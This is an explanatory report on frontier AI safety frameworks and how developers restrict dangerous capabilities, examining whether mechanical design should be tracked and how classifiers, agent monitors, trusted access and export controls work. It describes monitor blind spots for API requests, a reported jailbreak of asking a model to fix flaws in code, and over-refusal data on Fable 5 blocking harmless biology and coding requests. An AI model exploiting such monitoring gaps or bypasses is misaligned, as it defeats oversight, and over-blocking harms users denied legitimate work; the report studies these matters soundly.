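Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers first identify the serious risks their models pose. For each one, according to METR's quotation of the code, they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A developer that identified a serious risk from mechanical design would have to define levels for that risk too.

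OpenAI wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU code and Californian law. It covers four fields, and its threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Rules | Fields covered | Nuclear weapons | Conventional weapons and general engineering |
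|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Under research, with no High or Critical level | Not listed |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | No threshold | Weapons development, energy and robotics named under automated research, but not tested |
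| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, fields as of version 3.0 | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI | Included in CBRN | Not listed |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over AI | Included in CBRN, but the upper levels describe only biological and chemical threats | Not listed |

Summaries of these rules go out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 comparison lists nuclear weapons and cyber operations under Anthropic's policy. That was correct for version 2.2, but the thresholds in the July 2026 version cover neither field.

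Yet Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it can take measures such as pausing development even when the policy doesn't require them. A developer's list therefore shows what it has committed to examine, but the developer may restrict other things too.

### Nuclear and conventional weapons

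OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons until April 2025, when it moved them to its Research Categories, where it studies possible harms and develops tests but sets no High or Critical level. Its main reasons were that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting, and that it takes fissile material and specialised equipment that few people can get.

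OpenAI doesn't track nuclear risks because it can't run the tests that its rules require, even though a nuclear explosion could easily kill thousands of people. A list of tracked fields is therefore a poor guide to which harms would be worst.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for radiological weapons, because Gupta and colleagues measured uplift for radiological plots in a public study. Amazon, whose framework covers CBRN weapons, retrained its model after the result. OpenAI's rules suggest stronger safeguards and consultation with the US government if it finds similar uplift, but they set no level at which it must delay a release.

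None of these lists includes conventional weapons, although developers still have rules about them. OpenAI's wider safety work covers many harms below the "severe" level, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy. But the frameworks set no thresholds for fields they leave out, so they don't require developers to measure a model's ability in those fields before release. A developer might learn only from its users that a new model is much better at weapons engineering.

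Of these frameworks' rules, Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering engineering. It applies to models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. The company tests models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what current models do well. It also argues that faster AI research could soon lead to all the other dangers.

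A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also does so if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

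year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

This bar is extremely high for a test of engineering. A model could help a small group design a dangerous machine long before it could replace a research department. Using AI research as a stand-in for other fields also assumes that it will be automated before them or at about the same time. Targeted training on mechanical design could make that assumption false, because it might quickly improve a model's engineering without improving its AI research much.

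### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI presented the change as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only as a response to the Hugging Face breach.

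OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 list of fields seems to be current. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, so the old levels were still in use.

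In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but doesn't list them. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity before the update appeared, and OpenAI described the safeguards in the model's announcement instead. OpenAI still hasn't published the safeguards that a Critical model in biology would require.

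### Would mechanical design qualify?

OpenAI tracks a field only if the risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. Mechanical design probably meets this criterion, because an armed group might use a model to develop weapons that its members couldn't engineer themselves. Former Boko Haram members have described using chatbots to maintain weapons and design explosive devices, so the first part of this path is real. Nobody has shown that it leads to thousands of deaths, but the criterion requires only a plausible path.

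Measurement is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI needs tests whose scores closely track the potential for severe harm, and for now neither computer-aided design nor simulation meets this criterion. BenchCAD's scores track a model's usefulness to engineers, so a model that places clamp jaws correctly will score higher whether or not it could help anyone build a weapon. Simulation tests have the same problem, since lowering the strain in a stent takes much the same skill as lowering it in any other metal part.

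The harm also has to be severe, and whether mechanical design meets this criterion depends largely on which of OpenAI's two definitions one uses. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, so it would take twelve such attacks to kill 2,000. A single attack on that scale would not meet the higher bar, but a model that made such attacks much more common could, because the deaths don't all have to come from one event. One attack would be enough under the lower bar in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

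Harm is "net new" if the same people could not have caused it, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021. States and engineering companies already had CAD and simulation programs, so a model adds little for them. It may add more for people who have never used such programs, although experts had to set up the stent simulation before Astra could improve the design. Until someone runs a trial with novices, there is no good evidence that the harm would be net new.

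The last criterion is the easiest to meet, because an explosion or a collapsing structure harms people immediately, and any deaths are irreversible.

A field must meet all five criteria, so mechanical design and simulation don't qualify today. A narrower field, such as weapons engineering, would be more likely to qualify. Its risk would be easier to measure, because evaluators could ask novices to build harmless devices that require some of the same skills, much as biologists use harmless viruses in their trials. Restricting help with it would also affect far fewer ordinary engineers.

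### The case for a short list and the case against

Each field on the list needs a description of the feared harm, a set of tests and people who can interpret the results. If the same staff had to cover thirty fields, they would probably rely more on quick tests whose results have doubtful meaning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

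False alarms would also become more common. Suppose the tests in each field have a 5% chance of wrongly putting a safe model over the threshold, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14% with three fields and about 46% with twelve. A developer that kept getting false alarms might delay useful models or begin to ignore the tests.

Keeping the list of covered fields short also limits how many people the safeguards affect. Restrictions on exploit-writing mostly affect people who work in security, but extending them to mechanical design would affect anyone who needs a simple part such as a bracket.

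Critics answer that a developer can shorten its list without making anything safer. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. Besides moving nuclear weapons, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework, which it said didn't fit the criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. Thezvi adds that other developers do some of the same things.

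Requiring that a risk be measurable can also become circular, because a developer has less reason to pay for tests in a field that isn't on its list, and a field can't get onto the list without tests. OpenAI's Research Categories are meant to solve this problem. The company could add weapons engineering to them and begin developing tests without restricting any users. It has not done so, even though the categories already include risks that it can't yet measure well.

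When a model's general ability improves, it may become more useful in dozens of fields at once, but OpenAI's rules require the company to look for the change in only three. Testing each field separately can also miss harm that depends on a combination of skills. For example, a model might be only moderately good at breaking into networks and understanding industrial processes, yet be dangerous when it uses both skills to attack a water plant.

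Existing categories cover some of these combinations, such as cyberattacks on industrial systems. In biology, a model can reach the Critical level by using laboratory equipment to do all the engineering needed to make a dangerous agent. Anthropic includes dissemination, which is partly an engineering problem, in CB-2. The rules therefore cover engineering skill when it supplies the remaining steps toward a listed harm, but not when the harm would come from engineering alone.

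Developers have a stronger case for restricting only the few fields their safety rules cover than for testing only those fields. Restricting mechanical design, for example, would place a large burden on ordinary users for an uncertain benefit, but testing models' ability in it before release wouldn't affect them.

### Thresholds on general ability

A developer could instead set a threshold on general ability. If a model scored above a certain level on a broad index, or matched some earlier model, stronger safeguards would apply whatever the model was best at. The developer would not have to predict which field will become dangerous next.

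OpenAI already applies a general capability threshold in its own training. Constantin reports that it now requires continuous monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors examine the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to alert the company within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not monitored the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A general threshold reduces the number of judgements about capability, but someone still has to decide whether a partly trained model is as capable as Sol.

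OpenAI has since extended this approach. In September it called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI also keeps models in training off the live internet. These rules apply to frontier models in general.

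The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a task needs. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do only about 83% as much of this training as it could without monitoring. That is a large burden, but it falls mostly on the company, and an engineer can still use the finished model to design a bracket.

A general threshold is much more disruptive if it limits what users can do, because the developer can't tell from it which requests to restrict, and ordinary work suffers too. Every later frontier model would probably exceed the threshold as well, so the developer would have to keep raising it or the restriction would become permanent.

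Rivals would add to the pressure, since their models might reach the same capability threshold within months without similar restrictions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, and may make it only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase and its own safeguards remain stricter than the rival's.

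For models above its threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends security that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers, including states, and controls to stop a developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, from misusing the model. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

General thresholds can also apply safeguards in the wrong places. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, cyber scores rose sharply while several biology scores hardly moved. A threshold on an overall score might have tightened the rules for biologists because of the gains in cybersecurity. Conversely, a small model trained on genomes might stay far below the threshold and still be able to design viruses.

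A less burdensome option is to use general ability to decide when to test a model, and test results in each field to decide what to restrict. OpenAI already does the first part. Its framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and to smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. But the framework's tests cover only the tracked fields, so a large general gain doesn't lead to a test of weapons engineering.

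Adding a basic engineering test would be cheap. Running Astra on the 100 cases of BenchCAD 2.0 costs roughly $1,100 in model fees. The result would show whether design ability had jumped, but not whether the jump increased the risk of harm. A trial with people could show that, but it might need hundreds of participants and would cost much more. A developer could run the cheap test on every new model and save the trial for a model whose score rises far more than its general ability predicts.

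## Filtering requests field by field

To restrict a field, a developer needs a way to recognise the requests that belong to it. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in cybersecurity and biology with several layers of safeguards, and both accept that these will block some legitimate work. The same approach would work less well in engineering, because a drawing of a part seldom shows what the part is for.

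### How a request passes through the layers

Suppose a user asks Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed. The first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trained not to give help that its safety rules forbid. This is called refusal training, but instead of refusing outright, the model can explain the general biology and leave out the details that would make the answer usable in a laboratory.

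Safeguard classifiers, which are separate from the model, also check the conversation. A fast classifier looks for anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it finds something, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another type of classifier reads Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. If these suggest a harmful answer is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a further check decides whether to block it. OpenAI's examples of what the classifiers restrict, except for vetted organisations, include help with a failed respiratory virus experiment.

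When Astra works as an agent, a monitor also reads its reasoning and actions throughout the task for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. The monitor can pause or end the task, but it runs alongside the agent, so some harm may occur before it reacts. Some requests sent to Astra through OpenAI's API don't identify the conversation they belong to. The monitor can raise an alert about these, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it.

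Repeated warnings can lead OpenAI to review an account. Software does the first review, and sometimes a person follows up. OpenAI may then apply stricter settings that make Astra refuse most of the dual-use cyber work it normally allows. Biology has a similar setting. In more serious cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

Anthropic often sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and calls this a fallback. The rules differ by field and by model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, dual-use questions about virology or toxicology trigger a fallback on Claude Opus 5.5, while the weaker Opus 5 answers biology questions under older safeguards. Requests to write exploits trigger a fallback on both models. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a document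 in a project folder can trigger a fallback even if the user never mentioned its subject.

Several layers of safeguards catch more harmful requests than a single layer, provided they make different mistakes. If refusal training misses 3% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%, together they miss 0.3% when their errors are independent. If the classifier misses everything the model misses, the total stays at 3%. OpenAI therefore trains the model and the classifiers separately. But false alarms mostly add up. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks another 1%, about 3% of harmless requests fail.

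People can still get round these filters, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous documents, such as papers on making a toxin more potent, from the data before training the model. The developer can't then restore this knowledge for a vetted scientist by changing a setting, as it could to lift a refusal. But a model with web access may be able to find the missing papers.

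It is hard to decide where a dangerous topic ends. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply. Removing research on such toxins from a model's training data would also remove part of the history of a common medicine, and perhaps make the model worse at explaining how related drugs work.

To measure such side effects, a developer would train one model with the documents and one without, then test both on the dangerous topic and neighbouring ones. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data, partly to reduce personal information, but its account of the training gives no figures for how this affected the model's skills.

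In engineering, the BenchCAD experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of what removing training data can achieve. If the ten families of parts left out of the small model's training were of average difficulty, the model still had an overlap score of about 0.35 on them, nearly half its score after training on every family. A developer that removed every drawing of a weapon component might find that the model had still learned much of what it needed from ordinary brackets and gears. However, the experiment removed only practice exercises, and the estimate does not cover damage to neighbouring skills.

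### What the filters get wrong

Published error rates vary enormously, mainly because they count different things.

| System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | Requests refused, in ordinary traffic | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Requests refused, in ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with a fallback, as Anthropic forecast | Under 5% |
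| GPT-6 Astra | Harmless requests refused, in an outside biology test | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard access | Trial-exploit tasks not completed | 97.6% |

The two lowest figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes classifiers trained from written rules about what to allow and block. Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so the overall refusal rate can be low even if the rate for biologists is high.

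The 4.7% comes from SecureBio, which tested Astra on biology requests alone. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's tests show a smaller change in the same direction. Astra gave safer answers than Sol to dangerous biology questions, but its score for answering harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

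The last row shows how much defensive security work the safeguards stop. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved writing a trial exploit when it had standard access, and 92% when it had the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Its completion rate for authorised practice attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra had the skill to complete most of these tasks, so the safeguards account for most of its failures under standard access.

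A developer can choose to err on the side of blocking too much. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it calls a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. In cybersecurity, the margin was much larger than for any earlier Claude model. In biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost everything because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

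Users noticed at once that harmless requests set off the filters. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said Fable refused harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that standard cancer terminology set off the filter for an immunologist. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, programmers had trouble with words such as "unsafe" and "hook". Both are common in ordinary code, and "unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust.

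In an informal test by seconds0, Fable blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic meant to catch virology questions, so the overall rate of 36% overstates the filter's mistakes, but the high-school biology result shows how broad the filter was.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report what share is caught, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says Fable still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

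In cybersecurity, false alarms increased for a while. At the end of June, Anthropic announced a new cyber classifier that blocked one reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. By September, the fields in which Anthropic reported its lowest false-alarm rates included biology but not cybersecurity.

Filters also use computing power. The earlier classifiers added about 23% to the computation. Anthropic later introduced a first check that needs little computation. It examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first check can raise many false alarms without causing wrongful refusals, because it doesn't refuse anything itself. According to an article from the United Nations University, it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. With a final refusal rate of 0.05%,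 the second stage clears roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system uses one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that examines every exchange in full.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The share of flags that are right is:

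share right = (H × c) / (H × c + B × f)

H is the number of harmful requests, B is the number of harmless ones, c is the share of harmful requests the filter flags (the catch rate), and f is the share of harmless requests it flags (the false-alarm rate). The filter flags 95 harmful requests (cH) and about 50,000 harmless ones (fB), so roughly one in 530 flagged requests is harmful.

A better catch rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, about one flag in 500 would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% instead would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and one flag in 54 would be correct.

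A second check helps for the same reason. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 90 true and 500 false alarms remain, so about 15% are correct, although the system now misses ten harmful requests instead of five. This works only if the second check uses information that the first one missed. If both respond to the same alarming word, the second will confirm most of the first one's mistakes.

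Whether one correct flag in 530 is good enough depends on how the developer uses the flags. If the filter only blocks an answer, it interrupts more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, which may be acceptable for preventing a serious biological attack. The flags would be a terrible basis for banning accounts, since almost all of them are wrong.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a task. If an agent makes 200 requests during a design job and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is about 63%. If the chance per request is 0.05%, the chance of an interruption is still nearly 10%. An engineer who leaves an agent to run simulations overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after an hour.

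### One drawing, two purposes

The camera bracket from earlier sections could also hold its camera on a drone that an armed group uses to find targets. The group would ask for the same arm, foot and bolt holes as someone fitting the camera to a car, so a filter that checks only the request has to block both or neither.

The base-rate formula can be rearranged to show why this matters:

odds after a flag = odds before × (c / f)

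In the illustrative example, c / f is 95 / 0.5, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 190. For identical brackets, c and f are equal, so a filter that caught 95% of the harmful requests would also flag 95% of the harmless ones, and a flag would provide no evidence of the user's purpose.

Reading the model's activations wouldn't solve this. An activation classifier can detect that a model is about to describe something dangerous only if the activations reflect the danger. If the conversation never mentions a drone, nothing would lead Astra to treat the bracket differently from any other camera mount. The developer could ask what the bracket is for, but it usually can't check the answer.

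The purpose of a request can be unclear in other fields too. Growing a live virus is part of making some vaccines, and security professionals break into networks that their clients have asked them to test. Anthropic says the difference between such a test and an attack is who does the work and with what authorisation. But a request to break into a network is at least recognisably risky. Anthropic can block all such requests from ordinary users of Fable 5, and most of them will never notice, whereas in mechanical design the ambiguous requests include those for almost every bracket, hinge and gear.

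Sending flagged drawings to an older model would make false alarms less disruptive, but engineers would still notice the drop in quality. Going by Chen and colleagues' CAD tests, the average score for rebuilding a part from a drawing would fall by about 22 percentage points if Anthropic switched them from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. The armed group would also get the older model's drawing, which might be good enough to make a bracket.

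### Lists, whole projects and human reviewers

One reply is to ignore ordinary parts and block a short list of items with few innocent uses. Anthropic has done something similar for nuclear weapons. Specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude for a year, then wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. In a test with hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

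The classifier labelled 96.2% of all the test prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were concerning and that only about 100 may have been harmless. It raised no false alarms, but with so few harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In real use, it did flag some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East.

Some filters already cover parts of engineering. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block all requests to sabotage physical processes, such as power and water supplies, through digital means, which is the route to physical harm that needs the least manufacturing. Opus 5.5 has a separate filter for a small set of tasks in building frontier language models, including some programming for specialised AI chips. Anthropic says this filter shouldn't affect the vast majority of ordinary AI work.

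A list of weapon components could work the same way when the user names the weapon or the part has an unmistakable shape. Ryan Brobst's proposal to tighten safeguards on weapons manuals and replacement parts fits this approach. A manual usually identifies the weapon it covers. But if someone measures a replacement pin and asks a model to draw it, the pin may look like any other. A detailed list could also reveal to an attacker which parts matter most, and the nuclear specialists had to write theirs in a form they could share outside the government.

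Judging whole projects would catch more than judging single requests. A bracket reveals little on its own, but much more when it is part of an assembly with a drone, a camera and a release mechanism. Anthropic already uses a tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, and it correctly classified the Middle East discussions as harmless. OpenAI has given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk.

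However, a developer can only judge the part of a project it can see. An engineer may ask a model for one bracket and do everything else in a CAD program. Companies also have good reasons to keep unreleased designs private, and some have contracts under which the developer stores none of their data. To deal with this, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that looks for misuse in records held in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, some of them manufacturers.

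Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains why records over time matter. Someone using a stolen company account may send requests that each look ordinary, so only a change in the pattern reveals the misuse. Such records could help with engineering too, by showing, for example, that an account normally used to design kitchen appliances is now being used to design aircraft parts. The company may have won a new contract, though, so somebody has to check.

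Human reviewers could do that, but the number of flags limits what they can cover. At five minutes each, the 50,095 flags in the illustrative example would take about 4,200 hours, or more than 500 working days. The 590 left after the second automatic check would take about 49 hours. Five minutes may be enough to recognise a news discussion, but an engineer could need most of a day to work out what an unfamiliar mechanism does.

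Under Anthropic's new system, the customer's employees rather than Anthropic's carry out the human review. Customers had objected to outsiders reading privileged or confidential material, and many already employ people with the necessary clearance and training. This also helps in engineering, because a reviewer inside the company can ask a colleague what a bracket is for. Internal review offers much less protection if the company itself is planning harm.

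## Restricting users and whole models

A filter has to classify each request, and a drawing of a bracket contains little evidence of whether the request is dangerous. Developers and governments can instead restrict who may use a model, or temporarily withhold the model from most people. These controls depend less on recognising dangerous drawings, but they also shut out people whose work is harmless.

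| Control | Who decides | On what evidence | What everyone else loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access for one field | Developer | Who the user is and what work they do | Advanced functions in that field | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| One model sold with different safeguards | Developer | Who the customer is | Whatever the public version's filters block | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
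| Limited release | Developer | Tests of the model, then experience with its first users | The whole model | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Government limit | A government department | Its own information, which it may not publish | Whatever the order covers | The suspension of Fable 5 |

Trusted access and differing safeguards leave the model's general ability available to the public. Someone with an ordinary Astra account can't get help with an advanced exploit but can still ask for a gearbox design. Limited release and government orders can withhold that engineering help too, whether or not anyone is worried about it.

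### Trusted access for security work

The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, such as searching for unknown flaws. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give less restricted access first to selected professionals who defend networks. OpenAI declined to name the first organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it would watch how the model performed with them, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

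Restricting access by user depends almost entirely on the vetting. In the trial-exploit tests, Astra failed almost every task with standard access but completed most of them with a vetted defender's access. Anyone who gets approval dishonestly, or steals an approved account, gets nearly all of the ability. The developer has to keep monitoring approved users, but it can monitor them more closely because there are fewer of them.

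Developers vetting users can check for evidence that security work is authorized. A tester who wants to attack a company's website can show a contract with that company, and the company can prove that it controls the site by adding a file the developer specifies. The tester could still misuse the model later, but these checks identify a specific target and someone who agreed to the attack.

OpenAI has not named the first organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose those that protect the most people. A hospital with two IT staff may need the help more than a bank with a large security team, but the bank will probably pass a review more easily.

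Users without special access can also lose ordinary work to false alarms, and how much they lose depends on how they reach the model. Fried reports that when Astra's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review it. A flagged task sent through the API stops. A small firm whose design software is built on the API has nobody watching the screen to approve the next step.

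### One model, two products

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products with the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a more limited group.

Offering one model in two versions suits a developer because it has to train only that model and can move a customer between versions without waiting for a new one. But this barely restricts mechanical design. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity and biology, so they shouldn't block a drawing of a gearbox, and the public should get much the same design ability as Mythos customers.

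To restrict mechanical design in the same way, Anthropic would need a filter that recognises dangerous design work, which is hard because identical brackets can have harmless or dangerous uses. It would also need more versions of the model. If cybersecurity, biology and mechanical design can each be open or restricted, there are eight combinations, and with six fields there are 64. Account permissions would be simpler than 64 products, but somebody would still have to decide which permissions each customer should have.

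### Holding back a whole model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This stopped the public from using it for hacking, but it also excluded people who wanted a better model for unrelated work. Restricting access this way works even if nobody knows which requests are dangerous. It also gave some defenders a head start.

A developer can also delay a model for everyone. OpenAI told Fortune that it had delayed Astra by several weeks, first because it paused everything after the Hugging Face breach and then because it spent extra time on safety.

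A government review can now add to the delay before a release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary framework for examining some advanced models, which could give officials access for up to 30 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of the company's Astra model a "productive process". A month earlier, companies briefed on the framework still didn't know how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn from it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

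A review of this kind has a clear advantage over vetting because officials can try the model themselves, whereas a vetting team can only guess what an applicant will do with it. Thirty days is enough time to run a hacking benchmark several times, but not to run a trial like the eight-week one with novices in a laboratory. Officials would therefore learn more from a short review about cybersecurity than about biology or engineering.

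Any delay puts a developer at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its control of them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. In its new policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The argument also applies to limited release, but less strongly, because a developer that limits a release can keep training, learn from its first customers and charge them for the model, all of which it would give up if it stopped training.

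### Why OpenAI has so few engineering partners

OpenAI's new engineering capabilities are also available only to a small group. Apart from one heading, the known facts fit an unfinished product better than a safety limit. That heading, "Safely deploying with industry collaborators" in the company's November post, suggests that safety plays some part.

The voice-controlled device needed several revisions before a factory could make it, and OpenAI hasn't set a price for the new capabilities. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found partners through an open call to engineering and software companies. A developer that mainly feared misuse would have less reason to recruit this way, although it could still vet the companies that replied.

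OpenAI's safety rules don't require a limit here either, because mechanical design isn't one of the fields they track. The company also hasn't restricted the design ability it already sells. Paying ChatGPT customers can use Astra, which designed the device. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the post, so if that is the unnamed model that scored 0.875 on BenchCAD, the public waited only that long for it.

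Still, a small group chosen for commercial reasons can be useful for safety. OpenAI knows who its partners are, and their engineers can tell it what the model gets wrong and what it does surprisingly well. If OpenAI recorded which tasks the model made much easier, it would have some of the evidence on engineering uplift that nobody has yet published. But partners such as a carmaker and a racing team already employ skilled engineers, so OpenAI would learn little from them about how much the model helps novices.

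### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, less than two weeks after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported the next day that the US government had imposed export controls on the two models, citing national security.

A US official confirmed that the Department of Commerce issued the order. It required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The National Law Review calls it the first known use of American export powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

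The order didn't cover American users, but they lost access too, because Anthropic shut the models down for everybody instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Sorting them would have been hard because many people reach a model through another company's software. Suppose a contractor at an Ohio manufacturer asks the company's internal design assistant about a drawing, and the assistant sends her question to Fable 5. Anthropic sees only a request from the manufacturer. If the contractor is a foreign national, her use of the assistant may count as what lawyers call a deemed export, even though neither she nor the drawing leaves Ohio.

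Companies whose software automatically moves to the newest model could also have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a company that could quickly switch back lost some quality but not the whole service.

The government's reason is known mainly from Anthropic. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the government did not explain its concern in detail in the letter. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company said officials had described only one method, and only orally, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

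Anthropic replied that the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. If that is right, the order removed very little uplift, since an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

A request to fix code can be dangerous, even though defenders make such requests every day. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker needs the same information. How much the bypass mattered depends on what flaws it let Fable find in code that nobody had examined before. Anthropic's examples don't show this, and the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back.

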